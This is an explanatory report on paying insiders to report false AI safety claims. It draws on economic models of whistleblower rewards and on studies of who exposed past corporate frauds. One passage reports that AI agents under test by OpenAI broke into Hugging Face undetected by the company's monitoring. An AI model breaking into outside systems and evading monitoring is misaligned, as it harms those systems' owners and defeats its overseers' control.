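# Paying Insiders to Report False AI Safety Claims: Whistleblower Rewards and What They Could Do for Frontier AI

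## What a false safety claim is and why employees are likely to know of it

A whistleblower reward programme pays people whose information leads to a penalty, usually with a share of the money collected. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs the best-known one for people who report securities fraud. Some researchers want a similar programme for the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends an office that would investigate reports from inside the AI industry and pay whistleblowers a percentage of what a court or agency orders the wrongdoer to pay, something like the SEC's 10–30%.

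AI developers publicly say that they test their models for dangerous abilities, review the results before release and guard the models against theft. Outsiders mostly have to take these claims on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the company's employees do know these things, and whistleblower rewards are meant to persuade a few of them to tell someone with the power to act.

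### What developers promise

Many of these statements come from a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic released the first framework that September. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

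Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said that if a model proved capable of something dangerous, the company would add a given safeguard or pause. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, but kept a narrower one for when it is clearly ahead of its competitors. Much of what remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns procedure. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the tests it ran and the safeguards it has in place. It will either maintain the safeguards as described or report noteworthy changes. About once a year, it will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review will not assess outcomes.

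OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices fit emerging legal requirements. OpenAI commits to running a set of evaluations on each covered model before deployment, comparing the results with tiers of risk in areas such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, and holding back any model whose remaining risk is too high. The company also says it encrypts unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), requires several people to approve any access, and keeps detailed logs.

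Companies revise their safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Anyone who accuses a company of breaking its framework must therefore first establish which version was in force at the time of the alleged breach.

### Claims about procedure and claims about behaviour

A process claim is a developer's statement that it carried out a procedure, such as a test, a review or a security measure. A claim about outputs describes how the model behaves when someone uses it, such as "Our model refuses to help with nerve agents," and anyone with an account can start checking it. "Our specialists spent three weeks trying to make the model help with nerve agents" is a process claim, and using the model won't show whether it is true.

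The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the leading developers, draws a similar distinction in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). "Robustness" assessments apply independent methods, while "confirmatory" assessments examine how the developer performed its tests and whether its conclusions follow. An assessor can do a robustness assessment with access to the model, but needs records to do a confirmatory one. Homewood and colleagues list internal reports, system documentation, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code among the things a reviewer might ask for.

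The two kinds of claim depend on each other. A developer's announcement that its model lacks some dangerous ability is only as reliable as the search for that ability. Evaluators may also test a version with few or no safeguards that the public never gets to use, in which case an outsider who tests the released product is testing a different version. A statement that sounds like a plain fact about the model therefore rests on a process claim.

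A process claim can also be true when the process is poor. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance (whether the company did what its framework requires) from adequacy (whether that is enough to contain the risk). A developer that runs a weak test and describes it accurately has not made a false claim.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a new model with a safety report. According to the report, specialists spent 300 hours using the strongest available methods to try to get useful help towards a biological weapon from the released model, and found no serious ability. In fact, they spent 60 hours on a version from seven weeks earlier, before the last round of training, and skipped two of the methods the report lists. They did find no serious ability, but only in the older version and with this more limited testing.

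The evaluators know which version they loaded and roughly how long they worked. Their manager knows too, having approved the shorter schedule and read the draft report. The engineer who holds the logs may never have thought about biological weapons, but can look up the model identifier and the start and end times for every run.

An outsider sees a paragraph with the number 300 in it. If an independent researcher then gets worse results from the released model, the company can truthfully answer that the researcher used different methods.

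Real cases come close to parts of this. Anthropic (2026) includes a self-review from October 2024 on its policy page. In it, the company admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for instance by asking it to reason step by step or taking many answers and keeping the best. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, and had recorded the gap in an internal report. Nothing in the review suggests that anybody lied, but the public learned of the gap because the company chose to publish it.

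The other half of the example, the wrong version, resembles a dispute over Google. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written from the perspective of a campaign group, the Midas Project, describes how Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 in February 2026. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older model, that the existing evaluations applied, and that Google had also run further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. From the release dates and scores, Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That inference may be wrong, but the people who deployed Deep Think would know which model it ran on.

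### How much one employee knows

Insiders (current or former employees or contractors who learned of the facts through their work) are likely to know whether a process claim is true, because some of them would have had to do the work it describes. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) goes further, arguing that employees are much better placed than any regulator to detect risks because so few people outside the companies understand the technology.

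Some evidence comes from other industries. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organisation that did wrong, and at least 27 knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the lists contain famous people whose reports had some effect, and omit employees who saw only part of a fraud and never reported it.

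AI companies also deliberately divide knowledge among their employees. Anthropic's October 2024 plans described multiple clearance levels and role-based permissions, so that a thief or spy could reach only a little information. The same restrictions limit what honest colleagues can learn about each other's work. Homewood and colleagues include senior managers, board members and many employees among the people who cannot tell whether their own company follows its framework.

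In the invented case, the evaluators may believe that the company will release the version they tested, because a separate team trained it further. The log engineer sees 60 hours and has no reason to think that anyone has claimed 300. Whoever wrote the report may have copied the 300 figure from a plan. None of them knows anything that looks wrong by itself, and someone would discover the falsehood only by combining what they know.

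False process claims are published, so an evaluator can compare the report with what they remember, which a bookkeeper cannot do with a fraud hidden in the accounts of a foreign subsidiary. Redaction makes some claims impossible to check this way. The contents page of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, lists an appendix titled only "Appendix redacted". The company promises to give the unredacted final reports to at least 200 employees, but many of them will have had no part in the tests and won't be able to tell a wrong number from a right one.

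In some cases, perhaps no employee knows that a safety claim is false. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, no OpenAI employee could have reported the break-in as it happened. But the engineers who built the monitoring presumably had some idea, before the break-in, of how much it covered.

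### What a reward needs

An employee who reports a false safety claim can receive a reward only if the company broke a legal duty, and lying to the public about a safety test is not automatically an offence. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that finds its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards its staff consider easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. The paper calls it "highly uncertain" whether this would break any law. Since then, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and allowed regulators to fine them for false statements about catastrophic risk. Companies also have legal duties to investors and government customers, but a false statement to them usually breaches those duties only if it is material, meaning important enough to affect the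 decision of whoever relied on it.

An employee who reports a breach of a safety commitment could be sincere and well informed and still lose if the commitment is ambiguously worded. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, critics said the company's safety framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour that it had not fully applied. OpenAI replied that the text was ambiguous.

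A reward programme also needs a sanction large enough to share. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives the maximum fine under SB 53 as $1 million per violation. A programme that paid 30 percent of that would give the whistleblower $300,000. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The reward would therefore replace between six and seven months of income for someone who might lose their job, their shares and the goodwill of most of the industry. Several violations in one case would raise the reward, so its size depends heavily on how a court counts them.

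Finally, some authority has to be able to verify the report. Ganz and Koch ask that any agency receiving such reports have access to technical AI expertise, since otherwise it cannot tell a serious omission from a disagreement about method. The agency also needs the company's records, which can be hard to get. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Brundage and colleagues describe a level of assurance at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they consider it not yet feasible. An insider could make verification much easier by naming the log, the date and the model version to ask for, though someone at the agency would still have to read the log.

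### Payment, protection and warnings about danger

Rewards are easy to confuse with whistleblower protection, which is far more common in proposals about AI. Protection covers retaliation for making a report, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or harassment. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not lawfully punish someone for making. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal 2018) describes legal models that range from banning retaliation, to letting whistleblowers sue, to paying them. At best, protection leaves whistleblowers as well off as if they had kept quiet, while a reward can leave them better off. The law can offer either without the other, and SB 53 offers only protection.

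An employee may report that the company made a false statement, or may warn that it is doing something dangerous that breaks no rule. Much of the AI debate has been about such warnings. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn", arguing that ordinary protections cover illegal activity while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". Bullock and Arnold explain that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2025, would also protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if the employee cannot point to a violation of law.

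A programme that pays whistleblowers a share of a sanction, such as 30%, cannot reward someone for such a warning if the company broke no duty, because there is no sanction to share. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's story may worry about the cyberattacks, but only the misleading sentence about the tests could earn a reward. If the company had released the same model with the same weak safeguards and described both accurately, or had never promised tests, there would be no false claim to report.

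## Economic models of when a reward produces a true report

Suppose a company has published a false safety claim, the law punishes false claims of that kind, and an employee knows. The employee still has to decide whether to report it. Economists treat this decision as a comparison between what a report is worth to the employee and what it will probably cost them. In a simple version, the employee reports when

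p × s × F + m ≥ r × L

F is the sanction, s is the share of it that the programme pays out, and p is the chance that the report leads to a sanction. Their product is the expected reward. The employee adds m, the monetary value they place on doing the right thing, and weighs the total against the risk of retaliation, where r is the chance of retaliation and L is the loss it would cause in pay, equity and future jobs.

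### A worked example

Suppose the sanction is $50 million, the whistleblower's share is 20%, and a report has a 5% chance of success. A successful report would earn the employee $10 million, so the expected reward is $0.5 million. If retaliation would cost the employee $3 million and has a 60% chance of happening (roughly the rate among Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers), the expected loss is $1.8 million. That is $1.3 million more than the expected reward, so an employee who cares only about money stays quiet, as does one who would pay $1 million for a clear conscience.

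To close that gap on its own, the sanction would have to rise to $180 million. The share would have to rise to 72%, but the SEC's programme stops at 30%. Better protection would have to bring the risk of retaliation below about 17%. Several smaller changes could also close the gap together. With a 10% chance of success, a 30% share and a 50% risk of retaliation, both sides of the comparison equal $1.5 million.

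The formula slightly overstates the value of rewards, since most people would value a 5% chance of $10 million at less than $0.5 million. It also treats the risk of retaliation as the same whether or not the report succeeds. In *Crime, Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) assume that an accuser is more likely to face retaliation if the accusation fails. If so, an agency that acts on more of the true reports it receives makes reporting more attractive by both raising p and lowering r.

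### How large the reward should be

An agency wants reports because they can help stop companies from lying, so Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, looks for the smallest reward that would deter a violation. This reward is larger the more an employee stands to lose by reporting, so a young employee at a start-up may need a larger reward than a car worker about to retire. It also rises with the ratio of the violator's gain to the sanction. Minor offences can therefore need larger rewards than serious ones, because the law sets a low penalty for them and only a high chance of exposure can make up for it. A reward set as a percentage of the fine moves in the wrong direction, because a smaller fine produces a smaller reward.

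True reports sometimes fail because the agency is unconvinced or has too many cases, and Givati would raise the reward to compensate. He would also raise it when false reports are more likely to succeed. Successful false reports make honesty less valuable to a company, and a larger reward restores some of that value because it increases true reports proportionally more than false ones. But according to *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017), the best reward in Givati's earlier model, from 2016, does not keep rising with either the whistleblower's personal cost or the risk of false reports.

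### When honesty stops paying

A company that expects a fine whether or not it obeys the law has little reason to obey it. Beri and Baker stress that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. An agency can reject thousands of bad tips without hurting an honest company much.

Buccirossi and colleagues model a company that decides whether to break the law and an employee who sees what it did. The employee can report the company, truthfully or falsely, and the court sometimes errs. Suppose the court convicts 60% of the guilty companies that employees report and 20% of the innocent ones, and the sanction is $50 million. If employees report every guilty company and no innocent ones, the expected penalty is $30 million for breaking the law and zero for obeying it. If employees report every company, the expected penalty for obeying the law rises to $10 million, so breaking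 it adds only $20 million. A developer that stood to gain $25 million from a false safety claim would therefore make the claim only in the second case.

A penalty for failed reports can deter dishonest reporters without deterring honest ones. With a $10 million reward and the same $1.8 million expected loss from retaliation, a made-up accusation has an expected profit of $0.2 million. Any penalty above $250,000 removes that profit. An honest report is much more likely to succeed, so an honest reporter would still come forward at any penalty below $10.5 million. The paper concludes that large rewards need severe sanctions for fabrication, including criminal ones, since few employees could pay a fine of millions.

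This basic version also penalizes honest whistleblowers who lose their cases. The paper later adds a separate trial for the whistleblower, which is closer to perjury law, and the balance between reward and penalty still matters. A stricter standard of proof discourages both true and false reports. Of the policies compared, only making the legal system more accurate helps in every case.

Protecting whistleblowers without paying them can also attract false reports. Buccirossi and colleagues cite a model by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider in which unproductive employees make fraudulent claims to delay being fired.

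### Collusion and the price of silence

A reward must be smaller than the sanction, or a company and an insider could profit by staging a violation. If the company owed $50 million and the insider received $60 million for reporting it, the two could split the extra $10 million. A programme that pays 10–30% of the sanction never comes near this limit, but one with a guaranteed minimum might. A $2 million reward for reporting a violation that carries a $1 million fine would, in principle, make it profitable to stage one.

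If the reward is smaller than the sanction, the company can pay the employee to stay silent. In the example with a 60% conviction rate, a guilty company expects a report to cost it $30 million, while the employee expects a reward of $6 million, ignoring retaliation and penalties. Any payment between those figures leaves both better off, and it could take the form of a promotion instead of cash. Buccirossi and colleagues find that if such deals are easy to make, the reward has to exceed the fine to prevent them, which rules out keeping it below the fine.

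The solution is to make the deals harder to reach. The authors oppose any rule that employees must report internally before they can claim a reward, because it would warn guilty managers and give them a chance to make an offer. Deals are also harder when more people know the claim is false. At a 20% share, the company could afford to match the expected reward for at most five people, and a false claim about a large evaluation may well have more witnesses than that.

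Companies can also respond to rewards by withholding information from workers. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. The manager shares the information when rewards are moderate but withholds it when they are very high, and reporting then falls because the worker has nothing to report. AI developers would have a ready justification for withholding information, since they already restrict it to protect their models from theft.

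In a related result, Iwasaki (2025) finds that as outside rewards grow, the likelihood of a report inside the company first rises and then falls to zero. Losing internal reports could matter for AI safety, because an employee who complains internally before a release may get the test redone, while a sanction usually comes after the model is in use.

Hiring could also suffer. *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot and Mungan, 2024) describes employers who turn down productive people for fear that they will report wrongdoing. An employer that intends to break the law hires someone only if the profit that person adds exceeds the expected punishment from the risk that they report. With a 2% chance of a report and a $50 million sanction, the threshold is $1 million. A sought-after AI researcher probably exceeds it easily, but a junior tester may not. De Mot and Mungan concede that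 evidence of this behaviour is hard to find because employers have good reason to hide it.

### Why the reporter's motive matters

So far m has been a single number, which leaves out differences in motive. Heyes and Kapur (2009) model whistleblowers with three possible motives: to improve social welfare, to impose costs on the wrongdoer, or to clear their conscience. Their model has no rewards. According to De Mot and Mungan, Heyes and Kapur study how readily a regulator should act on tips and how severely it should punish the companies those tips expose, and they find that the best policy depends on the motive.

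The reporting condition helps explain why. Someone who wants to clear their conscience gets m by telling the authorities, so an m of $1.3 million would close the gap in the worked example. Someone who wants to prevent harm gets m only if the report works. With a 5% chance of success, that person would have to value success at $26 million. An agency that ignored most tips would therefore lose reports from people who want to prevent harm long before it lost reports from people who want to clear their conscience. Someone with a grudge might report whether or not the accusation was true, and a harsher sanction would make the revenge more attractive.

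Real people mix these motives. Of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, at least 26 appeared to have some moral motive, and at least ten also seemed to bear a grudge. A grudge does not make a report false, and an agency that dismissed everyone who had one would lose a lot of good evidence.

### Threats and what an investigation gives away

A company may not know who reported it, but it can see when an investigator arrives. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró I Miquel, 2019) models a wrongdoer who threatens to punish a potential witness if the authority intervenes. The authority must decide how far to act on the witness's message, which it cannot verify.

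If the authority intervenes after every report and at no other time, an intervention proves that somebody talked. The company can then threaten to retaliate against the witness if an intervention occurs. As long as the threat works, the witness says nothing, no investigator comes, and the company never has to carry it out. The authority does better to make interventions a less reliable sign of a report, by sometimes intervening without one and sometimes not intervening after one.

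Suppose the company threatens an employee with a $3 million loss after any inspection. If the authority inspects after every report and at no other time, reporting raises the employee's expected loss from zero to $3 million. If the authority instead inspects 60% of the companies it receives reports about and 20% of the others, the expected loss is $1.8 million with a report and $0.6 million without one, so reporting adds only $1.2 million. Carrying out the threat also does the company more harm, because it has to punish employees who didn't report when a random inspection occurs.

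In a reward programme, ignoring 40% of reports has the drawback of lowering p and therefore the expected reward. Extra inspections without a tip also make it harder to infer that someone reported, and they don't lower p, though somebody has to pay for them. In the invented case of the 300-hour test, requesting the log of that one evaluation would point to a handful of people, while requesting all of last year's evaluation logs from several developers would reveal much less about who had talked.

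### Several witnesses: racing and waiting

Paying only the first person to report can set off a race to report, according to a theory developed for crimes with several participants. As Buccirossi and colleagues recount, Spagnolo (2004) showed that rewarding the first participant to confess with money from the others' fines spreads distrust and can deter the crime altogether. In Bigoni and colleagues' (2012) laboratory experiment on price-fixing, such rewards produced very high reporting rates and made the cartels increasingly unstable.

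Insiders race to report only if each has enough evidence to win the reward alone and is worse off for coming second. A cartel member is worse off because whoever reports second pays a fine. An AI evaluator who only watched a colleague misreport a test loses just the chance of a reward, and may be relieved that someone else took the risk. Nobody will race to report if the expected reward is $0.5 million and the expected loss from retaliation is $1.8 million.

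In that situation people are more likely to wait for each other. Suppose two employees who report together have a 25% chance of success, compared with 5% for one reporting alone. They split the 20% share equally, and each faces a 40% risk of retaliation. Each expects a reward of $1.25 million and a loss of $1.2 million, so each would report if they could count on the other, but neither would report alone. They may also be unable to find out what the other thinks, because asking is risky.

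How the authority combines accusations can make the waiting worse. Pei and Strulovici consider someone who could commit two offences, each with a different witness and no evidence except testimony. A judge convicts if it is likely enough that at least one offence took place. When the punishment is severe, the judge ends up convicting only if both witnesses accuse, so the offender commits at most one offence. A witness who sees an offence then infers that the other witness probably saw nothing and will probably stay silent. As a result, accusations depend less on guilt, and adding witnesses makes even their combined testimony less informative.

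Judging each alleged false claim separately, on its own evidence, avoids this problem. An AI agency would risk recreating it by opening a case only after several complaints had accumulated about one developer, such as one about security and another about biological testing. Logs also help, because a witness who has good logs may not need a second witness.

Colleagues may also keep quiet because the truth implicates them. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models British hospital staff who privately believe a report but won't support it because giving evidence would expose their own conduct. Protecting the original whistleblower doesn't remove that risk, so it can bring in more reports without raising the share that management upholds. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who testify, based on the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel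 members. The paper draws on past scandals but does not test its theory on data. The theory fits the 300-hour case fairly well, because the manager who could best confirm the shorter schedule is the one who approved it.

Another remedy is an allegation escrow. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes this as a confidential system that matches accusations against the same party, so that a fearful witness speaks only as part of a group. An escrow is hard to combine with a prize for the first reporter, unless the programme goes by the date each person deposited their accusation. It also delays reports, and a dangerous model may be in use before a second witness comes forward.

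### Claims that take an expert to judge

The authority in these models can make mistakes, but it has to be right reasonably often. Buccirossi and colleagues assume that a court errs in less than half of cases, both when the company is guilty and when it is innocent. Leaving retaliation aside, if both error rates are 10%, a programme can set the penalty for a failed report anywhere from one-ninth of the reward to nine times the reward, and only true reports will be worth making. At 45%, the penalty has to be between about 0.8 and 1.2 times the reward. At 50%, true and false reports are equally likely to be rewarded, so no combination of reward and penalty can make only true reports worth making.

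AI safety claims probably cover most of that range. In the 300-hour case, the logs would show how long the specialists worked and on which version of the model. It would be much harder to judge whether they used "the strongest available methods". The company and the employee could each find respectable experts to support them, and an agency without its own experts would be close to guessing. A reward for disputing such a claim could attract weak accusations while leaving good ones with a poor chance of success.

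The 5% chance of success in the worked example is well outside what Buccirossi and colleagues assume. That 5% accounts for everything that can go wrong with a true report, including the agency never reading it. Hiring people who understand AI evaluations could raise the chance and reduce the number of false reports that succeed, whereas paying whistleblowers a larger share makes both true and false reports more tempting.

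The models also assume that the employee knows whether the company broke the law. At an AI developer, someone who sees one part of a testing programme may sincerely accuse the company of skipping a test that another team ran. A penalty for fabrication won't and shouldn't deter that person. Rewards may make such mistakes more common. Buccirossi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who worries less about invented tips than about a large bounty, which "could motivate individuals to view honest conduct as suspicious." Beri and Baker accept that violations of AI rules may not be clear-cut, and suggest that the whistleblower office include a body that employees can ask, before they report, whether they have reasonable cause.

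## Records of who uncovered past corporate frauds

Economic models describe when an employee would report a false claim, but not how often employees actually do. The lists of famous whistleblowers that Beri and Baker drew on don't help much, because they omit every fraud that a journalist or an auditor exposed. A better method is to start with a set of frauds and find out who exposed each one.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. Leaving aside the cases that a company's own management or board revealed, employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but still only about one in six.

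### How the authors decided who revealed each fraud

The authors began with shareholder class actions, in which investors jointly sue a company for misleading them. Law firms file these almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so a serious fraud at a large company is unlikely to avoid one. Law firms also file many weak suits, which the authors had to remove. Of 2,171 suits, 501 were against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. The authors then dropped suits that judges dismissed, that settled for less than $3 million, or that concerned wrongdoing by outsiders such as underwriters. Finally, they removed 14 in which the company could not have known the bad news when it made its optimistic statements.

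The remaining 216 cases are frauds only in a loose sense. Companies almost always settle such cases without admitting anything, so some may have involved gross negligence or honest mistakes.

For each case, the authors read about 800 news articles to find who started the process that exposed the fraud. A research assistant and at least one author classified every case independently, and the authors repeated this a year later. As a check, they looked at share prices around the date they thought the fraud became public. Prices fell by an average of 20% over two days, which suggests the authors had usually picked the right date.

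Dyck and colleagues credited only the first person or organization to expose each fraud. They gave no credit to Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower, because the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* had already started the scandal. They credited the media only when an article named no other source, but the method probably still undercounts employees because, as they acknowledge, an employee may have secretly tipped off the reporter.

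### Employees, regulators, journalists and the rest

Management or the board revealed 64 of the 216 cases, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The study excluded these and calculated each group's share of the other 152. The table compares the shares in the 2007 working paper with those in the September 2009 draft of the published article.

| Who revealed the fraud | 2007 working paper | 2009 draft, before adjusting for short sellers | 2009 draft, after adjusting |
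|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 18.3% | 17.1% |
| Short sellers | not in abstract | 3.5% | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | not in abstract | 16.9% | 13.8% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 16% | 14.1% | 13.2% |
| Media | 14% | 15.5% | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 14% | 11.3% | 10.5% |
| SEC | 6% | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | not in abstract | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | not in abstract | 3.5% | 3.3% |
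| Law firms | not in abstract | 3.5% | 3.3% |

Much of the difference comes from short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. They have good reason to spread bad news about a company and to hide that they did. The 2009 draft therefore credits a case to short sellers if bets against the company were unusually high in the three months before the fraud came out. This moved 17 cases to short sellers, ten of which the authors had previously credited to management or the board. Employees still had 26 cases, but their share fell because the total rose from 142 to 152. The auditors' share had already dropped from 14% to 11.3% before this adjustment, possibly because the authors reclassified some cases between versions.

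The employees' share changes little under two other ways of counting. It is 16.8% when cases are weighted by the size of the settlement or fine, and 18.8% among the 112 cases in which the authors were most confident about who uncovered the fraud first. Weighting by size raises the media's share to almost 24%, presumably because a big scandal does more for a journalist's career. Employees account for 12% of all 216 cases, which include those that management or the board revealed.

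The authors think employees do well at uncovering fraud because they come across evidence in their normal work, while a short seller or a lawyer has to go looking for it. In their statistical model, a group without inside access was 15 percentage points less likely to reveal a given fraud. The difference disappeared when larger cases were given more weight, apparently because outsiders find it worthwhile to investigate when enough is at stake.

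### The health care comparison

Under the False Claims Act, a person who brings a qui tam suit over a fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of the money recovered. Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, so these rewards are more often available to their employees than to most other workers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 7 of the 17 health care frauds (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%). Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap (p = 0.005).

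The difference could have other explanations. Employees in regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, or health care companies might have flatter hierarchies, in which more people can see what executives do. After controlling for both, a health care fraud was still about 37 percentage points more likely to be revealed by an employee, compared with 27 points without the controls.

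They also checked whether rewards had produced many baseless accusations. Their filters removed 13 of the 30 suits against large health care companies, or 43% (the draft gives 37%, which doesn't match its own counts), and 58% of suits in other industries. This is only mildly reassuring, because these are shareholder suits. An employee's baseless qui tam suit would not appear in the data if the share price didn't react.

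The comparison is good evidence that money matters, but it falls well short of proof. There were only 17 health care cases, so crediting two of the employees' cases to someone else would lower their share from 41% to 29%. At least one case in the industry also seems to have had nothing to do with a reward. Weston Smith, the vice president who came forward at the hospital company HealthSouth, filed no suit. The study lists avoiding legal liability as his possible benefit, and he was later sentenced to 27 months in prison.

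Health care may differ in ways that the controls miss. A nurse or a billing clerk can often recognise a bill for treatment that nobody gave, whereas few people at a bank can recognise a misvalued loan. But the comparison group includes defence contractors, whose employees can also bring qui tam suits. If rewards work, including these companies would make the measured gap too small.

A larger problem for anyone designing a reward programme is that the 41% is a share of only the frauds that came to light. Rewards could raise that share by exposing frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, or by getting employees to report frauds that a regulator or journalist would soon have found anyway. The second effect is much less valuable, though it still helps if the fraud ends sooner, and the two can't be told apart in the data.

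### What happened to the people who came forward

The 2009 draft also examines 27 employee cases individually, one more than in its main count. In ten, the employee stayed anonymous. Of those who were identified, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Several moved to another industry or another town.

The case most like a false AI safety claim is that of George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities. The paper gives his case as an example of an employee encountering misconduct by management while trying to maintain safety standards. Galatis appeared on the cover of *Time*, fell out with colleagues and probably received a payment to leave. He said, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't."

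These people chose to speak, so they presumably expected to lose less by it than the colleagues who kept quiet would have. The paper concludes that its figures understate what the average employee would lose.

Some employees who exposed fraud received large payments. Qui tam suits appear in 29% of the cases with a named employee, and the three that had settled paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Both $35 million entries are for Donald McLendon, who is listed under two companies. The suits took between five and ten years. Fear of legal liability seems to have been at least as common a motive as money, since it was relevant in 35% of the cases. In another 29%, the employee sued for wrongful dismissal. The study could not establish whether these employees were fired for complaining internally or spoke out in revenge for being fired.

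Auditors also often suffered for exposing a client's fraud. Half of the 16 who did so lost the client within the year or shortly afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where some other outsider revealed the fraud. They didn't win noticeably more new clients to make up for it. AI developers may one day hire outside firms to check their safety claims, and those firms would face the same temptation to stay quiet. Journalists were the exception, as none of the 17 studied had moved to a worse job a year later, while 12% of comparable colleagues had.

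In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of public companies more protection against dismissal for reporting fraud, but no reward. Employees revealed 21 of 114 cases before the Act (18%) and 5 of 38 after it (13%). These are too few cases to show that the protection failed, but they show no sign of the increase its supporters hoped for. The share of cases revealed by auditors, whose duties and legal risks had grown, rose from 6% to 24%.

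### Frauds that nobody discovers

All these figures cover only discovered frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of large American public companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for similar frauds at these companies.

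The authors compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting one. They then assumed that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. Under those assumptions,

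detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

If, for example, 6% of Andersen's former clients and 2% of the other companies were caught, the true rate of fraud would be 6% in both groups, and normal scrutiny would detect only a third of it.

The estimated detection rate depends on what counts as fraud. It was 29% for securities frauds that auditors uncovered and 34% for accounting restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts. It was 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for accounting cases that the SEC pursued. The paper treats the first two figures as the most reliable, because new auditors were well placed to find such problems. Combining them gives a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24–45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came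 to light. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% of large companies are committing securities fraud at any time.

The first assumption has some support, despite Andersen's reputation. Before the collapse, its clients did no worse than other companies on eight measures of actual or likely fraud, after adjusting for differences such as size and industry. From 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, the two groups were again caught at statistically similar rates. If Andersen's clients were in fact more dishonest, normal scrutiny would be catching more than a third of frauds. The second assumption is almost certainly false, since no amount of scrutiny finds everything, which would mean that even more fraud goes undetected. The weakest evidence is the data on frauds that auditors uncovered, because it covers only 21 cases. The 168 restatements are a much larger sample,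 though a restatement need not involve fraud.

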